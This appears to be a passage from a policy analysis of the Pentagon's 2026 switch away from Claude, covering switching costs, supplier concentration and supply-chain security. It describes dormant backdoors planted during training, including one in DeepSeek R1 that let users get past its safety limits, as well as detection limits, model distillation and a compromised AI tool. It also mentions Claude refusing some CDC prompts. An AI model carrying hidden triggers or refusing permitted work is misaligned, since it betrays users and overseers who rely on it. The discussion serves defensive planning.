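The steps can overlap, since staff can rewrite prompts and test a new model on an unclassified network while they wait for approval to use it on secret data. But approval takes the longest, and an agency can avoid that wait only by having a second model accredited in advance. The Pentagon had no such model in February 2026.

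### The move off Claude

In mid-February, an official who wanted to push Anthropic out conceded that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because the other developers were "just behind" in specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The concession is more believable because the official was threatening Anthropic at the time and had reason to play down the difficulty.

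On 6 March, a week after Hegseth announced the six-month phase-out, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told senior leaders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the order extended to systems for nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare, and to contractors' work for the department. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative. Exempted work could therefore continue to use the products after the six months, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

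The deadline would have been 27 August, counting six months from Hegseth's announcement, or 2 September, counting 180 days from Davies's first memo. Her second memo, of 2 April, restarted the 180-day count and moved the deadline to 29 September.

Users complained in March about the change from Claude. An official told Reuters that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. An IT contractor said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, called the change costly and "a loss of productivity." A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle.

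By September the official account was much more positive. Michael told Vincent and other reporters on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the remaining tenth or so of the classified work would follow by the end of the month. About eight months after the designation, the spokesperson told MeriTalk that all use had ended.

Michael gave a narrower answer on CNBC on 20 November, the latest public statement on the matter. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and added that it did not use Claude for the things Anthropic refuses to do. This does not rule out other uses. Some contractors may not have finished replacing Claude either. In mid-November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply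 Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) still warned contractors that rely on Anthropic's models of legal risk and disruption.

### How far to believe the official account

In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, and that the military was reportedly struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The reports they link to for the struggle date from March, when the phase-out had barely begun, so they are weak evidence about October. Their doubt about adequacy is stronger, because Michael's figures do not address it and an agency can move all its work to a new model but do that work less well.

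The evidence from outside the Pentagon's leadership is thin, and most of it is old. The March complaints came from people who used the tools every day, but most were anonymous and Reuters could not show how typical they were. The memos are written evidence, but of deadlines rather than progress. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. Michael described Maven's move as months old by 10 September, which fits that report only if the move came soon after June.

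Michael also did not say what the 90 percent was a percentage of. Suppose 100 applications used Claude, and 90 of them were simple chat windows that staff moved in an afternoon. The department would have moved 90 percent of its applications and still have most of the difficult work to do. The figure would be more informative if it were a share of users' hours or of critical missions.

His report that Maven's users prefer the new ChatGPT should be read with similar care, because they were probably comparing a recent model with one that was several months old. They compared "newer versions" of ChatGPT with the Claude they had used before. The Pentagon's copy of Claude was static, and a department that was removing Claude presumably did not install newer versions.

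Still, Michael is probably right that most of the classified work has moved. He made a specific claim to reporters who talk to the people doing the work, and the users who complained in March have had months to contradict him. Their silence supports his claim, though less strongly than it would if the system were unclassified. If he is right, the Pentagon replaced its only frontier model on classified networks in roughly six to eight months.

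That time is a poor guide to how long a replacement normally takes. Some staff delayed because they expected the ban to end, which slowed the move. But pressure from senior officials sped it up. The order came from the secretary of defense, and an official told Reuters that staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this." An ordinary change of supplier would not get that much attention from senior officials.

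### How long approval takes

Before 2026 a new product could wait a very long time for security approval, as Anthropic's did. Kahn called software changes in the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months." In March, Saunders expected that certifying a new system to replace an existing one would take 12 to 18 months.

The process then seems to have become much faster. Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) reported that newer AI companies were getting onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months. That figure came from the companies, which benefit if customers and investors think approval is now easy. At least one of them, EdgeRunner, was describing what the military had told it to expect.

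OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks on 27 February. On 1 May, nine weeks later, Breaking Defense described the models of all eight companies in that day's announcement as approved for secret networks and above. Tech Times reported that the department was still testing OpenAI's models on 8 June. These dates are a rough check, but they are consistent with approval in under three months, followed by several more weeks before people could rely on the model. The approval time alone therefore understates how long a replacement takes.

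Saunders may have been too pessimistic because a model can be added to an environment that already has approval. A Navy document on cloud computing refers to "inherited" security controls, which are protections a system takes over from the cloud it runs on and which reviewers need not examine again. A new model on Palantir's platform would presumably benefit in the same way, since the network, storage and user accounts stay the same, and reviewers could concentrate on the model. Reviewers may instead have checked less, and an outsider cannot tell which happened without the approval records.

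### The Navy's cloud

Inheritance makes it harder for an agency to change its cloud provider, because the agency has to win approval again for everything it had inherited. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, gave this as one reason for buying cloud services from Microsoft without competition in 2025.

NAVSEA's *Justification & Approval for Federal Acquisition Regulation Subpart 16.5 Acquisitions* describes a system built entirely from Microsoft's own tools for databases, encryption keys, monitoring and networking. Fifteen Navy programs use it for work that includes testing weapons and planning operations. To move them to another provider, the government would have to "re-engineer the solution from the ground up", which would take at least 36 months, and pay for two clouds during the work.

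The Navy blacked out the cost of moving, but GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026), a ruling on a small contractor's protest against the award, puts it at about $80 million. Microsoft's order was worth $64.6 million over up to three years, so moving would have cost the Navy about $15 million more than staying, even if Amazon had provided the same service free for that period. This is vendor lock-in, although the Navy had signed no clause that forbade it to leave.

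The estimate comes from officials who had to explain why they were not holding a competition, so they had a reason to make switching look hard. GAO did not test the estimate. It denied the protest because the contractor, G2 Ops, had not shown that the order used its protected technology. The Navy did ask all four companies on the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and Amazon, Google and Oracle replied that they could not support the full system in its current configuration or in the time available. Those replies are unsurprising because the current configuration consists of Microsoft products.

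Owning the design did not help much. NAVSEA told GAO that it was moving to a cloud architecture that the government had developed and owned. An agency can own a system's entire design and still be unable to move it if the parts come from one supplier. Governments that plan to run open-weight models on rented clouds could have the same problem, because they would own the model but not the storage, keys and user accounts around it.

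NAVSEA's remedy is to use open containers in future. A container packages a program with the supporting software it needs, so that the program can run on a different system, as Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025) explains. Containers should make the programs easier to move, but they will help less with the service that passes data between the Navy's unclassified and secret systems. Other clouds sell similar services, but NAVSEA says only Microsoft's has proved able to handle the types and volume of data involved.

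Replacing a model in Maven may have taken about half a year, while replacing the Navy's cloud would have taken at least three years. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for a completed replacement and the second is an estimate by people who did not want to switch. But the difference is large, and it supports the intermediaries' view that the model is one of the more replaceable parts of a military AI system.

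### Counting suppliers by their shares

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of suppliers' squared shares. It ranges from nearly 0 to 1 when the shares are fractions instead of percentages. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of suppliers, which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

Suppose that an agency uses three models, and that one of them does 70 percent of the work, another 20 percent and the third 10 percent:

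- HHI = 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54
- Effective number of suppliers = 1 / 0.54 ≈ 1.85

The agency has three contracts but fewer than two effective suppliers. If the main model's share grew to 90 percent and the other two had 5 percent each, the index would rise to 0.815 and the effective number of suppliers would fall to 1.23. Reporting the effective number every year would make it much harder for an agency to present a token second contract as diversity.

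Each model's share of spending is the easiest measure to collect, but a model that costs little may be used for the most important work. Shares of requests or of users' time would be better measures. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any of these figures for its classified networks.

The index also doesn't measure whether one supplier could do another's work. NAVSEA gave Amazon a separate cloud migration order without competition, and Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2's Protests* (2026) puts the two orders at $76 million and $65 million. The shares are 54 and 46 percent, so the index is 0.50 and NAVSEA has 1.99 effective suppliers, almost the maximum for two companies. Yet Amazon had told NAVSEA that it could not take over Microsoft's part, so NAVSEA had no substitute for that work.

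### What extra models do for availability

A made-up example can show how much reliability an agency gains from additional models. Suppose the analyst's platform works 99 percent of the time and each model works 95 percent of the time. The analyst needs the platform and at least one model.

With one model, the service is available 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 of the time, or about 94.1 percent. With three models that fail independently, all three are down together 0.05³ = 0.000125 of the time, so the service is available 0.99 × 0.999875 of the time, or about 98.99 percent. If some event also stops all three models at once 2 percent of the time, availability falls to 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.999875, or about 97.0 percent.

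| Arrangement | Available | Days lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 94.1% | 21.7 |
| Two independent models | 98.8% | 4.6 |
| Three independent models | 99.0% | 3.7 |
| Three models and a shared failure 2% of the time | 97.0% | 10.9 |

Adding a second model saves about 17 days of downtime a year, while adding a third saves less than one. With two models, nearly all the remaining downtime comes from the platform, which more models cannot improve. Raising the platform's availability from 99 to 99.5 percent would save almost two days, about twice as much as the third model. An agency that already has two good models on Palantir's software should therefore spend its next dollar on Palantir's reliability, or on a way to work without Palantir.

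The agency loses about seven days to the shared failure, which is most of the lost time in the table once there is more than one model. A cloud outage would cause such a failure if all three models ran in the same cloud. So would a broken network link or a dispute with the intermediary that supplies all three.

The agency could add a second platform with its own copies of the models. If both platforms ran in the same cloud, a cloud failure would still stop both, and the agency would lose about 7.3 days a year instead of 10.9. If the second platform ran in another cloud that failed independently, the agency would lose about eight hours a year. Most of the benefit comes from the separate cloud, which Michael's count of model developers leaves out.

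These figures assume that the analyst can switch immediately. Suppose instead that the main model fails three times a year for six days each, and that staff need two days to move to the other model. They lose six days a year even though the other model never fails. If moving takes longer than six days, the backup doesn't help. This example covers only temporary failures. If a supplier leaves permanently, the agency has to complete the whole replacement, and the useful figure is how many months that takes.

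### A test that would settle it

The Pentagon already has records of when each replacement model won approval, how many workflows staff rebuilt or abandoned, and how many exemptions Davies granted. These would partly show how easily one model can be replaced by another. Since Davies would consider an exemption only where no viable alternative existed, the number granted would be the department's own count of the cases where it could not yet replace Claude. Publishing the totals would reveal little to an adversary.

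The better test is a timed switching drill with published results. Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to test a fallback regularly is the germ of it, but a drill that measured replaceability would need more than a day without the main model. It might work like this:

1. Choose about 20 applications, from simple summaries to long automated workflows, and write a fixed set of tasks for each.
2. Have experts score the current model's work on those tasks.
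3. Switch off the model without warning, and record how long staff take to get each application working again with another.
4. Have the experts score the new model's work after a day, a week and a month, without telling them which model produced it.
5. Add up the staff hours, and publish the times and the scores, with the classified details left out.

The agency would have to run the test in two versions. In the first, staff would switch to a model that is already approved and runs on the same network, which would measure how well the agency could cope with an outage or a sudden dispute. In the second, they would start with an unapproved model and go through every step, which would show whether three months is now normal or took an emergency effort. One command could also try moving to another platform or cloud, since the Navy's figures suggest that these cost the most to replace.

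The scores after a month matter most for the doubt that Toh and Mullins raised. If most applications were working again within a few days and did about as well as before, Michael and Karp would be right to treat the model as a replaceable part. If the summaries recovered but the long workflows did not, the agency would know which workflows to build for two models from the start. The agency would need to repeat the drills every year or so, because a model used as a chatbot this year may be running a command's logistics the next.

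## How the number of suppliers affects security

Each AI developer an agency adds gives spies and saboteurs another company to break into and gives the agency another product to test. But if the agency relies on a single developer, one flaw or theft affects everything it does with AI.

Which problem is worse depends on what an attacker needs. Suppose that each supplier has a 5 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year, and that the breaches are independent. Going from one supplier to three could then have any of these effects:

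- If each supplier holds a different third of the agency's data, the chance that spies get something rises from 5 to 14.3 percent. They get only a third as much each time, so the expected loss stays the same.
- If every supplier sees all the data, the chance that spies get everything rises from 5 to 14.3 percent, because any one supplier will do.
- If an attacker has to compromise all three at once, for instance because the agency compares their answers, the chance falls from 5 percent to 1 in 8,000.

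The table applies this to four threats and three ways of buying.

| Threat | Direct purchase | Intermediary | Open-weight model run in-house | Effect of adding developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden behavior from training | Agency relies on the developer's security and its own tests | Platform can compare models, but someone could tamper with the platform | Agency can test freely, but may not know how the model was made | Better, if the agency compares their answers |
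| Theft or copying | Rivals copy the public version | Rivals copy the public version | Rivals download the same model | Little change |
| Breach at a firm with many agencies' data | Depends on whether the developer receives the data | One firm's software handles many agencies' data | Agency has to protect the data itself | Worse, if each developer sees the same data |
| Failure of a shared cloud or chip supplier | Every model in that cloud stops | The platform may stop too | No outside cloud, but the same chips | Little change |

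### Hidden behavior introduced during training

A model learns its behavior in training, so someone who interferes with the training can change that behavior without leaving any code for a reviewer to find. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, are particularly concerned about changes that stay dormant during testing and take effect only in use. An affected model might underrate an adversary's forces in intelligence summaries or write insecure software. They report one small real case, in which a security researcher planted hidden behavior in DeepSeek's R1 model that let users get around its safety limits.

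Testers can find a consistent political slant fairly easily because it shows up in ordinary use, but dormant behavior is much harder to find. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, spent several years on this problem through its TrojAI program. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese 2026) credits the program with pioneering detection methods but describes challenges that it did not solve. A model that passes today's tests may therefore still be unsafe. Reese, who managed the program, asked in an interview with AFCEA, a military communications association, "can we actually trust any of the models that are being deployed". Banerjee and Aarne add that developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent outages but weaker ones to look for tampering that customers never notice.

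A second developer helps more against sabotage than against the other three threats, provided the agency uses one developer's model to check the other's work. If ChatGPT summarizes the analyst's thirty field reports and Gemini compares the summary with the originals, a saboteur has to tamper with models at both companies. Dividing the work between the two models helps less, because a tampered model affects only half the work but the agency is roughly twice as likely to have one.

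The check is also less useful if the two models are related, for example because one was trained on the other's output. According to OpenAI, as reported in Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models. It is uncertain whether a hidden flaw would pass from one model to the other this way. Still, an agency that wants an independent check on ChatGPT should probably choose Gemini over Grok.

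Using more models also leaves fewer testers for each one. An agency with six skilled testers can put all six on one model or two on each of three. This is a good reason to limit the most sensitive work to two models, even if staff can choose among more for routine tasks.

Of the three routes, direct purchase gives an agency the best chance to find out how the developer protects its training, because the agency can make the answer a condition of the contract. An intermediary is better placed to compare several models, but its platform is one more place where someone could tamper with them. An agency that runs an open-weight model can confirm that its copy matches the published one, but this check detects only tampering after publication. If the agency trains the model further on its own data, its staff also become a risk. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign governments the most likely attackers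 and rate insiders as moderately likely.

### Copying, and the US advisory of September 2026

Spies can steal a model's trained parameters like any other file. A rival can also copy many of a model's skills without breaking into anything, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. A Reuters report carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* described an example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

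On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness."

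The agencies concede that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale and to how the companies got access. The companies used proxy services that hide a customer's location, premium subscriptions shared among teams, and resellers that obscure the user's identity. The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the open-weight model that British and American testers assessed in July, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot had denied in July that it built the model by distillation.

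Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI and Anthropic released those models after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 early that year. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The error doesn't undermine the general charge, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

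China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral practice, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chinese officials had reportedly been more accommodating in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

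The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The US official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still requires computing power.

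The Pentagon's choice of suppliers has little effect on this copying, because copiers use the publicly sold versions, which would be on sale anyway. But the agencies' proposed remedies could affect government users. The agencies advise developers to subtly alter answers to accounts suspected of distillation, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. A government office that has just bought commercial access and starts processing a large archive might look much the same, and could get worse answers without knowing why. An office that buys directly can ask the developer to exempt it, but a developer may find it harder to recognize a customer that buys through a cloud catalog or a reseller.

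### Elbaum's argument

Three months earlier, the computer scientist Sebastian Elbaum had argued in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026) that distillation can erase a military advantage. The Pentagon builds its most advanced systems on models that are also sold to the public. Firewalls protect the copies on classified networks, but a rival can distill the public version. If the rival finishes before the Pentagon has built the model into its own systems, the Pentagon loses its advantage before using it. Elbaum cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one on a popular leaderboard fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent.

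There is some evidence that China's military uses American models in this way. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents for *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one case, researchers at a Chinese military intelligence and cyber unit wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code, then used the summaries to train a domestic model to run entirely inside military networks. GPT-3.5 was already old by then, so the case is better evidence that the method works than that China is catching up.

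Elbaum's first remedy is to place Pentagon staff inside the leading developers to spot important advances, then pay the companies to give the military exclusive use of a model for a while before its release. A recent executive order already provides for up to 30 days of early government access, but that is too short, because approval for classified networks has been taking nearly three months even at the faster pace of 2026. A useful period of exclusive use would probably have to last most of the four to six months between a developer's releases, and few companies would hold back their best product for that long without a great deal of money. The Pentagon would also become more dependent on whichever company agreed.

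Elbaum's other remedy is to keep tuning models on fresh field data, which a rival cannot obtain by querying the public version. This seems more promising because it works with any supplier and makes the government's existing data more valuable. But it also requires more testing, and Elbaum says the department's testing cannot keep up with the current pace of updates.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is less worried. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." But by Elbaum's argument, a rival with a nearly equal model could still have the stronger military if it used that model better.

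### Breaches at shared firms

A breach at a model developer does not necessarily expose an agency's data. When Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified systems, Anthropic could not read analysts' questions, so an intruder in Anthropic's systems could not have read them there either. Intermediaries such as Palantir are a more attractive target because their software combines data from many sources. Palantir runs the classified version of Maven on approved networks, so the main danger is probably a flaw in the software, which would affect every combatant command.

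Rival developers may also rely on the same smaller firms. The startup Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, suffered a large breach in 2026 (Biometric Update, *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*). The hackers claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, a figure Mercor did not confirm, and Meta reportedly paused its work with the company. In August, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the same three developers also shared a testing vendor. An agency that contracted with all three to spread its risk would have reduced that risk less than it expected, because the developers shared suppliers.

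Mercor traced its breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many developers use to connect their applications to AI services. In October attackers struck the tool again. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reconstructed what happened:

1. In May, the company behind LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing a master key. It removed the file but did not cancel the key.
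2. In October, an attacker used the key to take control of the project's code and released a version that stole users' passwords and access keys.
3. The bad version stayed online for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times.
4. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could reach.

This complicates the case for using several developers. A common interface makes it affordable to use three models, but its failure can expose all three. An agency can reduce the risk by owning the interface and delaying updates until someone has reviewed them. Classified networks already do something like this, since they run only approved software. Slow approval is a nuisance when the Pentagon wants a new model, but in this case waiting even a day would have avoided the bad version.

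### Shared clouds and chips

The Army's Modern War Institute expects many military AI capabilities to depend on models in commercial data centers owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A CNAS (2026) commentary suggests that the Pentagon's future in AI may depend more on commercial infrastructure than on commercial models, because any one developer's lead is likely to be brief. Contracts with several developers do little to reduce this dependence when their models all run in one cloud, as the availability calculation showed.

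Using several clouds does not protect an agency from losing access to a developer's models. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, businesses that reached them through different cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. An agency that wants protection against losing either a developer or a cloud needs at least two of each, with every model available in every cloud.

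Losing a chip supplier would take longer to affect the agency. Chips already in a data center keep working if their maker stops deliveries, so the agency would lose the ability to expand and replace hardware before it lost service. Google and Amazon design their own chips, which gives some protection against trouble at Nvidia. But even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories to make advanced chips, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and a war over Taiwan could cut off several designers at once.

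An agency that runs its own computers can keep working through a cloud outage, but only if its building has power and its staff can make repairs. A large cloud company can spread the same work over several sites. In-house hosting may therefore be less reliable for a small agency.

### Open weights

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 joint statement in which a group of companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Palantir defended open-weight models on security grounds. The companies said that concentrating capability in a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. They have commercial reasons to say so, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models and Palantir sells the platforms around them. The leading closed-model developers did not sign the original statement.

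Adversaries can inspect and run the same models. In 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military assistant, ChatBIT, on an early version of Meta's Llama. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had few ways to enforce them once the model was public. The project used only 100,000 military dialogue records for training, and Reuters could not confirm how capable the result was. Scale AI built Defense Llama on a later model from the same family, so the Chinese and American militaries have both drawn on Meta's work.

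Open-weight models also carry risks because nobody can withdraw them. The developer cannot recall a version that turns out to have a serious flaw, or prevent others from removing its safeguards. An adversary who knows which model an agency runs can study an identical copy for as long as it likes. Further training on secret data would make the agency's version less predictable to the adversary, but it would still have much in common with the public one.

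A harder question is whether agencies should use Chinese open-weight models. In a July letter to US officials, the Little Tech Association, which represents startups, accepted stricter requirements for models that a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction develops, controls or operates remotely. It opposed applying them to public weights that an American organization hosts itself, unless foreign control, remote access or data exposure continues. Hosting the weights at home prevents a foreign company from reading the data or cutting off the service, but hidden behavior from training could still appear without any connection to China. Since current tests could miss it, a national security agency has good reason to be stricter than the letter proposes, even if an ordinary business does not.

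An American open-weight model is a good second source for American agencies that use a closed model. They can run it without the closed developer's cooperation or cloud, so the two models are unlikely to become unavailable at the same time.

### Breaking up large technology firms

Antitrust law partly determines how many suppliers the Pentagon can choose from. In *Antitrust and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Foster and Arnold (2020) considered how breaking up the largest technology companies would affect the Pentagon's access to AI. They do not claim to have the answers, but offer a framework for research that divides the question into innovation, acquisition and containment.

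Smaller companies would have less data and perhaps smaller research budgets, which could slow innovation. But the largest companies buy promising startups and have less incentive to improve products in markets they already dominate. Foster and Arnold leave the net effect open.

The largest firms have little reason to accommodate the Pentagon because they don't need its money. Breaking them up might produce more specialized companies that depend on government contracts and have fewer foreign interests, which would give the Pentagon more influence. But winning federal contracts is expensive, and the process favors large firms.

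Supplier size affects containment, which means keeping useful technology from adversaries. Small firms often cannot afford defenses against state-sponsored hackers. Large firms can, but they have more points of vulnerability, and they hold a lot of data in one place for foreign intelligence agencies to steal. Foster and Arnold point out that the pieces of a company like Alphabet would still be large, so a breakup might not weaken security much.

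The framework is still useful, but the market has changed since 2020. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the giants that politicians wanted to break up. Dividing Google would put Gemini, Google's cloud and Google's chips under separate owners, so trouble at one company would be less likely to affect all three layers of supply. But it would not create another frontier developer, so the Pentagon would have the same number of models, and an independent Gemini might struggle to pay for enough computing power.

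The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman considers the national security case against breaking up large technology firms "backwards." In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that the United States needs breakups to stay competitive and protect its defense. He is responding to people such as Eric Schmidt, Alphabet's former chief, who have cited competition with China as a reason to leave the large firms alone. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a later CSET brief, argues that long-term American leadership requires a diversified market that new companies can enter, though it does not necessarily support breakups.

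In 1993, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Perry urged defense contractors to merge because budgets were shrinking, and 12 major companies became four. By 2016, the Pentagon was telling Congress that it did not welcome further mergers among its top weapons suppliers. The Pentagon would have even less power to reverse a similar consolidation in AI, because AI developers depend on it far less than defense firms do.

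### Evidence that is missing

The Pentagon could learn a good deal about shared risks by asking each developer for its main suppliers of training data, testing, cloud services and chips. The number of suppliers that appear on more than one list would be a better measure of the Pentagon's exposure than the number of developers under contract. The Pentagon would have to keep the lists secret, because an attacker could use them to choose targets.

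It would also help to know how often different models make the same mistake. Suppose ChatGPT gets 10 of 100 intelligence summaries wrong and Gemini checks all of them. If their errors are independent and Gemini also fails on one summary in ten, it should miss about one of the 10 faulty summaries. If it fails on six of those 10, the check catches only four. The switching drill could measure this overlap if experts scored every model on the same tasks.

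Elbaum's argument depends on how long a rival takes to get a usable copy of a newly released model, and how long the Pentagon takes to put the same model into service. Public estimates of both are rough. The Pentagon could measure its own delay by recording when each new model was publicly released and when a command first relied on it.

Hidden behavior is the hardest threat to measure, because one would expect no known cases in government models whether tampering were rare or tests were missing it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend government-led exercises in which specialists try to compromise systems under controlled conditions. The share of deliberate changes that testers missed would give agencies some idea of how much to trust a test that finds no tampering.

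## Whether a supplier may set limits on military use

Anthropic openly stated its limits on military use and refused to drop two of them, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon excluded the company under laws that Congress wrote with saboteurs in mind, although a saboteur who changes a model's behavior in training hides the change. Two federal courts have reached different results on whether the Pentagon could do this.

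### The "any lawful use" rule

In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Hegseth set the rule that Anthropic would not accept. He gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That language lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's policy forbids it.

Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Tillipman takes this to cover technical restrictions as well as contract terms. For example, a contract may allow a planner to ask a chatbot which of two bombs would do more damage to a bunker, but a model trained to avoid the subject of weapons may still decline to answer. Hegseth's reason for opposing both kinds of restriction was speed. He wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast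 enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," alignment being how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.

GSA has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies. Its draft clause would forbid AI systems from refusing to produce an output or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies." In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. GSA is addressing a real problem, but the draft wording would be hard to apply because a model's refusals come from its training, and even the developer may not know whether a particular refusal reflects a policy or a mistake.

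### The Pentagon's case against a private veto

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can do much about a company's board. Joel Thayer, who wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, accepts in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in Thayer's view, a company cannot expect to become part of military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations."

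Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, declared in the California case that Anthropic's leaders had described an exception procedure at a meeting on 4 December 2025, under which the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. If armed boats were closing on a ship faster than its crew could assign weapons to them, and software could do the job, an officer who had to call the company first might lose the ship. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and allowing exceptions by phone would have loosened that policy. Still, the risk of such a delay explains why officials talked about a veto.

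The policy of using several suppliers gives the Pentagon another reason to want a common rule, which would let staff move work between models without checking what each developer forbids.

### Anthropic's case for declining

In emails to Michael, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on engineering grounds that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake would be. The proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes," and Amodei denied second-guessing the department about its operations. A supplier can set limits based on what its product does reliably without taking control of military operations.

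Anthropic's argument about surveillance is the hardest of its points to answer. The company believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold location records, travel records and millions of public posts, but never have had enough analysts to combine them, so Congress had little reason to forbid it. A model could turn those records into a file on every person in the country, and each step might be legal. Limiting the government to lawful uses would not help, because the gap is in the law.

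The limits had also applied for as long as the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, and the department granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance while they were in force. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 26 February he wrote publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The government's one counterexample is that an Anthropic executive reportedly asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei had told the department, before it excluded the company, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

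Anthropic's case is weaker on timing. A seller that declines before the sale does the buyer very little harm. By February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, so a refusal then had a much greater effect than the same refusal would have had in 2024. The Pentagon had let itself become that dependent, but the troops using the system had no part in that decision.

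### Leaving it to the market

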